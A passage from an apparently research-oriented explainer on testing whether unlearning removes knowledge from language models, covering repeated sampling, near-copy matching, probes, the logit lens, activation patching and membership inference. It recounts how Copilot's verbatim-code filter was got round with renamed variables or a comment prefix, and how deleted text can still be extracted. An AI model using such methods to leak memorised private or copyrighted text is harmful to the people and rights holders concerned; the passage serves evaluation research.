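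A fairer measure of what NPO left behind is the amount by which its score exceeds the retain model's, divided by the amount by which the untreated model's score does. This share is 31 per cent with one answer and 47 per cent with 128. Sampling therefore revealed more than a single answer, but the gain was much smaller than the rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests.

On TOFU, BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO, unrelated to the BLUR benchmark) had a lower average score than the retain model, which never saw the authors, at every number of attempts. So for BLUR-NPO, these averages don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that unlearning does not make language models forget when they sample their answers. BLUR-NPO could still know more than the retain model, since it may remember some facts and guess less well on the rest.

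An example from MUSE shows how easily a lucky guess can be mistaken for memory. The question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. NPO's greedy answer was unrelated, but 669 appeared in at least one of 64 samples. It also appeared in the retain model's samples. A model guessing the new route number may well produce one close to 666.

The sampling settings also had a large effect. Many services limit sampling with top-p, a setting that keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. At a top-p of 0.2, taking more samples barely raised the scores on TOFU. When the question asked for the name of an author, Moshe Ben-David, the NPO model answered "Amos Golan", as did the retain model. Without a top-p limit, the true name appeared in at least one of 128 answers. A company can restrict these settings in its own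 product, which helps support the output claim, but people who download the weights can choose their own settings.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 after 128 attempts strongly supports the output claim. But that score is so far below the retain model's that it counts against the training claim about behaviour.

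### Copies with small changes

Sampling more answers does not help if the model always changes a word and the evaluator accepts only exact copies. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a filter that blocks verbatim copying. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of tokens from the training data. If so, the model has to choose another token.

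An exact-match test would find no verbatim copying in such a system, because the filter prevents it. But the filter did not change the models' weights, and they still produced close copies with a misspelling, different spacing or "&" in place of "and".

A commercial filter had the same weakness. GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When Ippolito and colleagues began typing a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they gave the variables French names, it completed the function in the same style. When they put a comment symbol at the start of the prompt, it reproduced the original function as a comment.

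They also compared exact and approximate matching on a model without a filter. The approximate test, which counted a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score against the true text exceeded 0.75, found up to twice as many cases. They chose this threshold by looking at examples and warned that it could count too many cases or too few.

In its reports on Gemma, Google counts an answer as a match even if it differs by a few edits, but still tests only one greedy answer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, relaxed both restrictions by trying to estimate the total probability of all continuations within five token edits of the true one. Adding up these probabilities directly is infeasible because even two substitutions in 50 tokens give more than a trillion variants. Estimating the total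 by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

Instead they used a form of beam search to find the most probable variants, then added up the probabilities of those close enough to the true text. This takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. The total is a lower bound because the search can miss some variants. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 per cent chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6 per cent chance of producing it or a close copy.

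They then tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles it had trained on. The table gives the share of passages that each test found. For sampling, a passage counts as found if its probability is at least 0.1 per cent.

| | Exact copy | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test (top left) missed about three quarters of the passages that the most lenient test found. Leniency caused few false alarms, since the rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero. But even the most lenient test missed more than 97 per cent of the passages, so relying on a single answer and exact matching explains only a small share of the failures to extract training text.

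Allowing small edits matters more for heavily memorised books. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages counted as extractable from Llama 2 70B only when the researchers did this. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero, because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 that could be sampled at that step. A tester who required exact copies would never have found these passages, however many samples they took. The differences were often trivial. In one case the model added a space after a dash, and this version had a probability of 78 per cent.

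### Memorised passages that sampling won't reach

The threshold of 0.1 per cent is useful for deciding what users might see, but a passage can fall far below it and still be much more probable than it would be without memorisation. To measure this, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compares books from Llama's training data with later books by the same authors, published after training had ended. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, is *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series. The researchers removed quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", from the later books. They then set the threshold for each earlier book at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to any remaining 50-token passage in its control.

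These thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3 per cent of the book had at least a 95 per cent chance of appearing verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7 per cent if close copies count. At a thousand attempts a second, a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to reach a 95 per cent chance of appearing.

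One control book is not much to base such a low threshold on. *The Da Vinci Code* has been discussed online for two decades, so some of its sentences may be easier to predict than those of a new thriller even if the model has not memorised them. But a stricter threshold does not change the result much, as 55.6 per cent of the book still passed when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher.

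The smaller figure is the relevant one for the output claim. Someone who tried each passage 100,000 times and took what they extracted to be all the model held would miss over four fifths of what it had apparently memorised. The rest counts as recoverable only if someone with access to the weights has a better method than sampling.

### Completing a text that was not in the training data

More attempts and looser matching also make false positives more likely, especially for short texts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports how often OLMo 2 32B exactly completed Wikipedia passages under greedy decoding. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54 per cent of passages from its training data and 1.84 per cent of passages from articles written after training, so predictable wording could account for about 24 per cent of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations,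 the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the only passage it completed from the later articles contained older text.

Even a long match does not prove that the model trained on a particular document. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and found about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 per cent of them.

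The explanation was that the training data still contained near-duplicates of the sequences. The researchers found them for every sequence in a random sample of those that survived. Many of the sequences were web boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's standard paragraph with a different surname. The researchers then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with the sequences. This removed nearly a third of the training data, but a model trained on the rest could still complete about 1 per cent of the sequences. Most of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

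A dishonest developer could also deliberately train a model on a text and still pass a check for shared word sequences. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent to have been in a model's training data, including a *New York Times* article, and created up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, choosing different positions each time. No copy contained a long run of the original, but after fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the original texts word for word.

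*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* objects that near-duplicates should count as training data, so these results don't make extraction unreliable as evidence of memorisation. That seems right for the claim about what the model knows, because it must have learned the genealogy site's paragraph from somewhere. But it doesn't settle whether the model was trained on a particular document, because the text could have come from another source, as could the much-quoted sentence from *The Great Gatsby*.

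The experiment also raises a problem for unlearning, because the retrained model is in effect a retain model and could still produce 40 per cent of the deleted sequences word for word. A developer who promises that a text will never appear again therefore has to find its near-copies too, or filter the output.

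## Can a model's internal states show what its answers omit?

Anyone with a language model's weights can record the intermediate results it computes before it outputs a word. When an unlearned model replies "I don't know" to a question about an author's birthplace, those results may still identify the correct answer, such as Warsaw.

Llama 3.2 1B, the small model in many TOFU experiments, has 16 layers. For each token, a layer receives a list of 2,048 numbers, changes it and passes it on. This list is the model's internal state at that layer and position. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the state by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Overlap scores depend only on the text generated from these probabilities.

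### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as its input. *LUMOS* (2026) gives a recipe for testing whether the states distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers write out each question twice, once followed by a correct answer and once by an incorrect one, which they take from the model's own mistakes where they can. They run the model on both texts and save the state $h$ at the last token in every layer. Then, for each layer, they fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

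$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is high for the correct answers and low for the others. They pick the layer whose probe has the highest AUC on one set of questions and report its results on another set. The model itself does not change at any point.

A probe of this kind tests whether the model recognizes the right answer. It reads the model's internal state after the model has processed that answer, so the probe's success does not show that the model could have produced the answer unaided.

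*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early use of probes on an unlearned model. It examined Eldan and Russinovich's Who's Harry Potter model, whose completions GPT-4 had scored 77 per cent lower for familiarity with the books than the original Llama 2's. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and trained a probe on every layer of both models. When the wrong answers were easy to reject, the probes identified the right one equally often in both models, and more often than the original Llama 2 did in its own answers. With more plausible wrong answers, the unlearned model's probes were slightly less accurate than the original model's probes, but still more accurate than the original model's own answers.

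The probes were not really needed to show that the knowledge had survived, because the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original when choosing between A and B, and better on short-answer questions. The familiarity rating gave higher scores for words specific to Harry Potter, which the unlearning method trains a model to avoid. The easy questions are also weak evidence, because a probe can get many of them right by picking whichever answer sounds more like a book about wizards.

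Lynch and colleagues also tried probes that find a pattern in the states without labels for the right answers. These probes were less stable, and in some layers of the unlearned model they did much worse than the model's own answers, possibly because they had picked up an unrelated pattern.

### A probe can learn the task itself

Researchers usually train a probe on correct answers, so it may succeed because of what it learned from those answers rather than what the model knows. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a model's internal states preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from those states.

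They measured the problem on a task from grammar, labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories, using the states of an early language model called ELMo. Then they made a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model cannot have learned labels that the researchers had just made up, so they attributed accuracy on this task to the probe's own memorisation. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

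$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes perform almost equally well on the real labels, but the large network does almost as well on meaningless labels, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) adds that a simple probe is less likely to have learned the task by itself, though simplicity does not rule this out.

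Control tasks also have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although in English it can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task looks nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that selectivity, the gap between a method's scores on real and random labels, gave the wrong ranking in one case. Its proposed probing method scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, and so appeared to be the least selective method, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite.

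Random labels are a poor control in tests of unlearning. In the grammar task, the same words appear in training and testing, so a probe can score well by memorising their labels. In a test of facts, the test questions are new, so a probe trained on random right-or-wrong labels would score about 50 per cent however powerful it was. The real risks are clues in the questions, such as implausible wrong answers, and training questions that give away facts about the same person. The best control is to train the same probe on a retain model, whose states cannot contain facts it never learned.

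Another solution is to keep the deleted material out of the probe's training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with an artificial language whose fine-tuning data omits some of its rules. The researchers train a linear probe on sequences that use only the kept rules, then test it on sequences in which a deleted rule replaces a kept one. The probe was not trained on any deleted rule, so high accuracy has to come from the model. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the rule or may now represent it differently from the kept rules.

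### Reading a middle layer through the output layer

The logit lens needs no training at all. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Since the state in a middle layer is the same length as the state in the last one, a researcher can multiply it by the output matrix early and see which tokens come out on top. For layer $l$, with state $h^{(l)}$ and output matrix $W$,

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W h^{(l)}\big)$$

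This often produces sensible words because each layer adds to the state, so the model's prediction builds up gradually. An answer can therefore rank near the top in a middle layer but not in the last.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, edited the weights of models such as GPT-J to remove one fact at a time, then used the logit lens to collect up to 20 candidate answers from the middle layers. The true answer was among the candidates 38 per cent of the time, even where the edited model's final output gave it no probability. Rephrasing the question and sampling 20 answers, which does not require access to the weights, recovered the true answer 29 per cent of the time.

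They allowed 20 candidates because even a short list can do harm. A phone number that appears on a list of ten has not been deleted in any useful sense. But a longer list is also more likely to include the correct answer by chance. One of their examples has the answer "Spain", and a list of 20 countries will often include Spain whether or not the model knows the answer. The 38 per cent success rate would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for facts the model had never learned.

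When Patil and colleagues changed the editing method to remove the answer from the middle layers as well, the recovery rate fell to 2.4 per cent. The defence worked less well against attacks it was not designed for. If a developer has trained a model to keep the logit lens from revealing an answer, the lens's failure to find it is weak evidence that the information is gone, because the training may only have moved the information to where the lens can't detect it.

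### Two ways to read a layer, two opposite results

The logit lens treats every state as if it came from the last layer. The tuned lens, a later version, learns a small correction for each layer. Dorna and colleagues tried a method between the two, which they called probing. They took the state at layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B and passed it through an output layer trained for ten rounds on the retain set. The resulting models scored poorly on every metric and showed no clear trend. The test did not help tell good metrics from bad ones, so they left it out of their comparison.

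The uniformly low scores don't show that the unlearned models had lost the facts, because the method may be bad at extracting information from layer 11.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix It*. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new output layer on 80 per cent of the forget set's questions and answers, then used it to generate answers to the other 20 per cent. On TOFU, with almost all the unlearning methods they tested, the model's middle layers leaked more than its ordinary answers did. On MUSE's news articles, several models reproduced almost no text verbatim in their ordinary output, but the new output layers recovered a significant amount of it.

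A linear probe can miss knowledge that a more powerful probe finds. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal states instead of training the model on its answers, had done well in earlier tests that used linear probes on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. But the new output layers still recovered a lot of hazardous biology knowledge from the RMU model when they generated free-form answers. A model can fail a multiple-choice test just by misranking a few options at one token position.

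The disagreement with Dorna and colleagues probably comes mainly from the probe's training data. An output layer trained only on the retain set cannot learn the forgotten facts, but it may also never learn how to read them from the model's internal states. One trained on the forget set can learn both the facts and how to read them. The output layer of Llama 3.2 1B is also a large probe, with about 260 million weights, and on TOFU the researchers trained it on 320 question-and-answer pairs. If they split the data by question, the probe saw about 16 of the 20 questions on each author and could have learned things that helped with the other four.

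One of their examples shows why a retain model matters. The question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the answer is 2005. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while the probes at layer 28 gave 2005 for all three. Three matching answers are unlikely to be luck, but a model could work out the year without having read the news article in the forget set, because John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported.

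Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a state can hold information which never affects the output. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to every token's score. Suppose there is a direction $v$ in the space of internal states for which the output matrix does exactly that, so that every entry of $Wv$ is the same number. Moving the state along $v$ leaves every probability unchanged, and the model could store a secret there without its ever showing. If the entries of $Wv$ differ from a common value by at most $\varepsilon$, then

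$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the secret $S$ and the next token $Z$ given the text so far, $C$, which measures how much the token reveals about the secret. On the right, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each value of the secret. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the output reveals less about the secret, but the state can hold as much information about it as before. So, in principle, output scores cannot rule out hidden knowledge, though this doesn't show that unlearning hides knowledge this way.

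The paper proposes an unlearning method, PARS, that trains the model against its own probes. After PARS, the model still answered 73.7 per cent of TOFU questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 75.9 per cent after NPO and 84.3 per cent before unlearning. Making the facts harder for a probe to read did little to stop repeated sampling from recovering them.

### Moving states from one model into another

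A probe shows that information is present in a state, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests directly whether the model uses it. A researcher copies a state from one run into another, runs the remaining layers and sees how the output changes.

Lee and colleagues built their Unlearning Depth Score on this idea. It compares an unlearned model with a retain model by inserting each one's internal states into the full model, which still contains the forgotten facts. They use only the part of each answer that states the fact, such as "historical fiction", because any model can predict the template around it. They supply the true text up to that point, as exact memorisation does. Calculating the score for one answer takes five steps.

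1. Run the full model and record the log-probability of each token in the fact.
2. Run the retain model on the same text. At one layer, copy its states into the full model at the positions from which the full model predicts the fact. The retain model never learned the fact, so the log-probability usually falls. Call the average fall per token $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ for layer $l$, and repeat for every layer.
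3. Keep only the layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ is above 0.05, which is a fall of about 5 per cent in probability. These are the layers where the full model's states carry something that the retain model's lack.
4. Do the same with the unlearned model's states to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$, and divide it by $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$. Treat ratios below 0 as 0 and ratios above 1 as 1. Call the result $r_l$.
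5. Average the ratios over the layers kept, giving more weight to layers where the retain model's states made more difference:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}$$

A score of 0 means the unlearned model's states work as well as the full model's own, so the fact is intact. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's states do at least as much damage as those of a model that never learned the fact. A model's overall score is the average over all answers.

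Here is an invented example with three layers.

| Layer (invented) | Fall with retain model's states | Fall with unlearned model's states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | not counted |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The score excludes layer 4 because 0.03 is below the threshold. It is (0.40 × 0.25 + 1.60 × 0.50) / (0.40 + 1.60), or 0.45, so unlearning did slightly less than half as much damage as never learning the fact would have done. At layer 14, the retain model's states cut the fact's probability to about a fifth of its original value, and the unlearned model's states to a little under half.

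Early layers tend to drop out because the swap leaves the full model's own states in place everywhere else in the text. After an early swap, the later layers can still attend to the question and retrieve the fact again.

### Testing the score on partly trained models

Lee and colleagues checked the score by applying it to models trained without some of the forget set, rather than to unlearned models. They expected the score to rise with the share of the set left out of training.

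| Share of forget set never seen | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores in the top and bottom rows are set almost by definition, because copying the full model's states into itself changes nothing, and the model that saw none of the set is the retain model that defines a score of 1. The two middle rows are the real test, and their scores are close to the expected 0.1 and 0.5. In a further test on 60 models with known training data, the score was better than ROUGE at separating models that had learned the facts from those that hadn't.

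The score can be very low for an unlearned model even when the wording of its answers has changed completely. Lee and colleagues computed it for a model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. The score averaged 0.076 over 361 answers, which suggests that the training had removed almost nothing.

The exception was yes-or-no questions, where the same model scored 0.624. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no answer and so changes the model more deeply. A simpler explanation may be that the first word of a yes-or-no answer states the fact, and this is where the model has learned to begin "I don't know". For most other questions, the evaluator has already supplied opening words such as "The author's full name is", so the model can't begin with a refusal.

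### Where the logit lens and patching disagree

For one answer, "historical fiction", Lee and colleagues compared patching with a version of the logit lens rescaled to the same 0-to-1 range. The lens gave 0.801, which suggests that unlearning had mostly removed the fact, but patching gave only 0.209. The lens showed complete erasure from layer 7 to layer 13, yet at layer 13 patching in the unlearned model's states did only 23 per cent of the damage that patching in the retain model's states did. At the last layer the two methods agreed exactly, because only the output layer remains and so both perform the same calculation.

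Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can rotate or distort the states so that a fixed output layer no longer reads them correctly, while the full model's remaining layers can still correct them. This may also be why Dorna and colleagues found so little at layer 11, which is among the layers the lens misread here. The lens's error here is only one example, chosen to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often the lens goes wrong.

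A weakness of patching is that it relies on a model that already knows the answer. This full model cannot be supplying the whole fact by itself, because patching in the retain model's states damages its output. But it might complete a faint trace of the fact that the unlearned model could never turn into an answer. A low score therefore shows that a trace remains, but not whether someone with only the unlearned model could recover the fact.

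A very high score can also be misleading. The ratio is capped at 1, so a model with badly scrambled states gets the same score as one that has forgotten cleanly, and evaluators need to check that the model still works. Lee and colleagues have tested the score only on TOFU, whose facts are short.

Without a retain model, a developer can skip step 2 and average the damage done by the unlearned model's states over all layers. Across 150 unlearned models, this gave almost the same ranking as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). The simpler score is useful for choosing between methods, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the information is gone, because it has no reference value for a model that never learned the information.

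### How common is hidden knowledge?

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports the largest survey, covering 398 public models and eight unlearning methods. Its measure, J-Access, estimates how close a piece of knowledge is to the model's output. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each internal number changed slightly. Most of the models, including some that had passed the standard tests of forgetting, kept much more access to the supposedly forgotten knowledge than a retain model has. The comparison with a retain model makes this stronger evidence than a probe's raw accuracy.

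ROUGE scores can also fail to reflect differences in how unlearning methods work. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compares methods that mainly suppress a model's answers with methods that distort its internal states. The two types can have indistinguishable ROUGE-L scores, but measures based on the geometry of those internal states reliably tell them apart.

### What a failed probe is worth

A probe can fail because the information is gone, or because the researcher chose the wrong layer, the wrong token or too simple a classifier. For example, after unlearning with RMU, linear probes found little WMDP knowledge where a trained output layer found a lot. Researchers can check the probe by running it on the original model. If it fails there too, its failure on the unlearned model isn't evidence that the information was removed.

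*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) examines whether two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, still carried an early sign of giving way after unlearning. The researchers trained a probe on the models' internal states to predict on which prompts the original model gave way. Its AUC was at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for R1, where 0.5 is chance, so they concluded that these states could not settle the question.

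The same experiment shows how a successful probe can be over-interpreted. After unlearning, a probe could still classify prompts into two contrasting conditions with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before, so the models had clearly not lost the distinction. But a model can encode which condition a prompt belongs to without acting on that information as before. QwQ handled it very differently after unlearning. At layer 56, late in the model, the average state for one condition had moved from +176 to −171 along the direction that used to separate the two.

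All these methods require the model's weights, and patching also requires a copy of the model from before unlearning. Researchers can use them on models with public weights, such as Llama or Gemma. If a chatbot's weights are secret, a customer, a regulator or an opposing expert in court has to work from its outputs unless the developer gives them access.

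## What does membership inference add?

Membership inference uses the probabilities that a model gives to a text, so it doesn't require the model's weights or internal states. A tester turns the probabilities into a score and guesses that the text was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call these tests attacks because they can violate privacy. For example, anyone who learns that a patient's record helped train a model for one disease also learns that the patient probably has the disease.

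Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a text, not whether it has the relevant knowledge, and neither implies the other. A model can be trained on a text and keep no detectable trace of it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained small models on each text once. Texts from early in training were harder to identify as training data than texts from near the end, and for many texts the attack did about as well as random guessing.

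A model can also learn a fact without training on a particular text that states it. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained their retain model on pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki but not on the novels, which were also missing from the model's original training data. Its answers to questions about the novels had an average ROUGE score of 28.9 out of 100, compared with 59.4 for a model trained on both the wiki and the novels. Some of the 28.9 probably comes from guesses and filler words, but the wiki also states many facts from the books.

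### Four ways to score a text

The simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss on a text suggests that the model has seen it. But simple or repetitive text has a low loss for any model. The zlib ratio corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib. Repetitive text compresses to a small size, so the division raises its score and makes it look less like training data.

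Min-K% averages $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the $k$ per cent of tokens the model found least probable. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model predicts very badly. Suppose training on "The author was born in Warsaw in 1867" raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.01 to 0.2 and of "1867" from 0.01 to 0.3, and leaves the other six words at between 0.3 and 0.9. With plausible values for those six, the loss, averaged over all eight words, falls from about 1.7 to 0.9. Min-K% with $k$ set to 25 averages over only the two least probable words, and falls from 4.6 to 1.4.

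Min-K%++ also considers what else the model could have written at each position. It replaces each log-probability with

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model at that position. It then averages the lowest $k$ per cent of these values. A probability of 0.05 is low if the model is nearly certain of another word, but high if thousands of words are plausible.

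Researchers usually summarise an attack by its AUC. An AUC of 0.68 means that if they pick one text at random from the training data and one from outside it, the score ranks the pair correctly 68 per cent of the time. This is different from classifying 68 per cent of individual texts correctly, which depends on the threshold the tester chooses. A threshold that rarely flags texts from outside the training data may also miss nearly all the texts in it.

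### Forgetting too much

An unlearned model should treat the forget set like any other text it has never seen. MUSE tests this with a privacy-leakage score. Using Min-K%, the researchers compute how well an attacker could tell the forget set from similar texts that were in neither model's training data. They do this for the unlearned model and the retain model, and compute

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}$$

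Comparing with the retain model helps because the two sets of texts may differ in ways unrelated to training. The ideal score is 0, and MUSE accepts scores from −5 to 5 per cent.

MUSE computes its AUCs in the opposite direction from usual, so a model that remembers the forget set has an AUC near 0 and a privacy leakage near −100 per cent. The last column of this table shows the results for MUSE's news articles converted to the usual direction, in which remembering gives an AUC near 1. GA stands for gradient ascent.

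| Model | ROUGE, continuing articles | ROUGE, answering questions | Privacy leakage | AUC, usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 1.00 |
| Retain model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 0.53 |
| NPO, with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 0.98 |
| NPO, with further training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 0.03 |
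| GA alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.51 |

The second NPO model almost never reproduces the articles, which supports the output claim. But its AUC of 0.03 means that it assigns the forgotten articles a lower probability than unseen ones in 97 per cent of pairs. Unlearning has lowered their probability so much that an attacker who knows this can reverse the guess and identify the removed articles as reliably as with an AUC of 0.97. The model also answers questions about the articles much better than the retain model does, so it fails on the knowledge claim too.

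GA alone comes closest to passing, but only because it made the model unusable, as shown by its score of 0 on questions about the retain set. If a model assigns equally low probability to all text, an attacker can't use those probabilities to tell which texts it was trained on. A privacy leakage score therefore means little unless the model still works.

Privacy leakage scores are also only as reliable as the attack used to compute them. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% results can vary widely with the texts the evaluator samples. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) says that testing random texts tends to underestimate leakage, because some texts are much easier to detect than others.

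### Does it work on large models?

The attack worked almost perfectly on MUSE's original model because the researchers had fine-tuned it on a small set of articles. Main training runs use far more text and often go through most of it only about once.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On text from across the Pile, the AUCs for the largest model ranged from 0.511 to 0.558. Code from GitHub was the only type of text on which any attack exceeded 0.6. The best attack overall subtracted a second model's loss from the target model's, to allow for text that is easy for any model to predict.

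The results are poor partly because the training data is so large and because texts outside it often share long phrases with texts inside it. When Duan and colleagues kept only outside texts with at most 20 per cent of their seven-word sequences in the training data, the loss attack's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780. They don't recommend this as a test, because it removes the hard cases.

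Hayes and colleagues asked whether a much stronger attack would do better. Their attack, LiRA, requires training many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of these models have seen any given text and half have not, so the attacker can estimate what loss to expect in each case. If the target model's loss on the text is $\ell$, the score is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x \text{ in training data})}{p(\ell \mid x \text{ not in training data})}$$

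They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in most attacks. When they trained target models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for an 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made the attack more successful. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained twice on half as much text.

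LiRA is impractical for checking whether a commercial model has unlearned something. Every reference model that did not see a text is in effect a retain model for that text, so a developer with enough compute to run the attack could instead train a retain model with a small fraction of that compute.

### Old articles and new ones

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 without reference models. They often used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members (texts in the training data) and later texts as non-members. But later texts mention new people and events, so an attack can succeed by detecting a text's age. When Duan and colleagues replaced their Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, their best attack's AUC on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

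An easy check is to try to separate the two groups without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple word-count classifier that did this on WikiMIA, a benchmark of old and new Wikipedia articles. The classifier caught 94.7 per cent of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the new ones, far better than the best membership attack on the same benchmark.

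Matching the dates of training and non-training data may not remove other differences between them. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.938 for an attack on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, but the recordings' acoustic features alone gave an AUC of 0.998.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing models partway through training. Developers shuffle the training data, so the texts just before and just after a given point should differ only in whether the model had trained on them. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5. The standard error was about 0.013, so the test could have missed a very small advantage, but not one large enough to help decide whether a model trained on a particular text.

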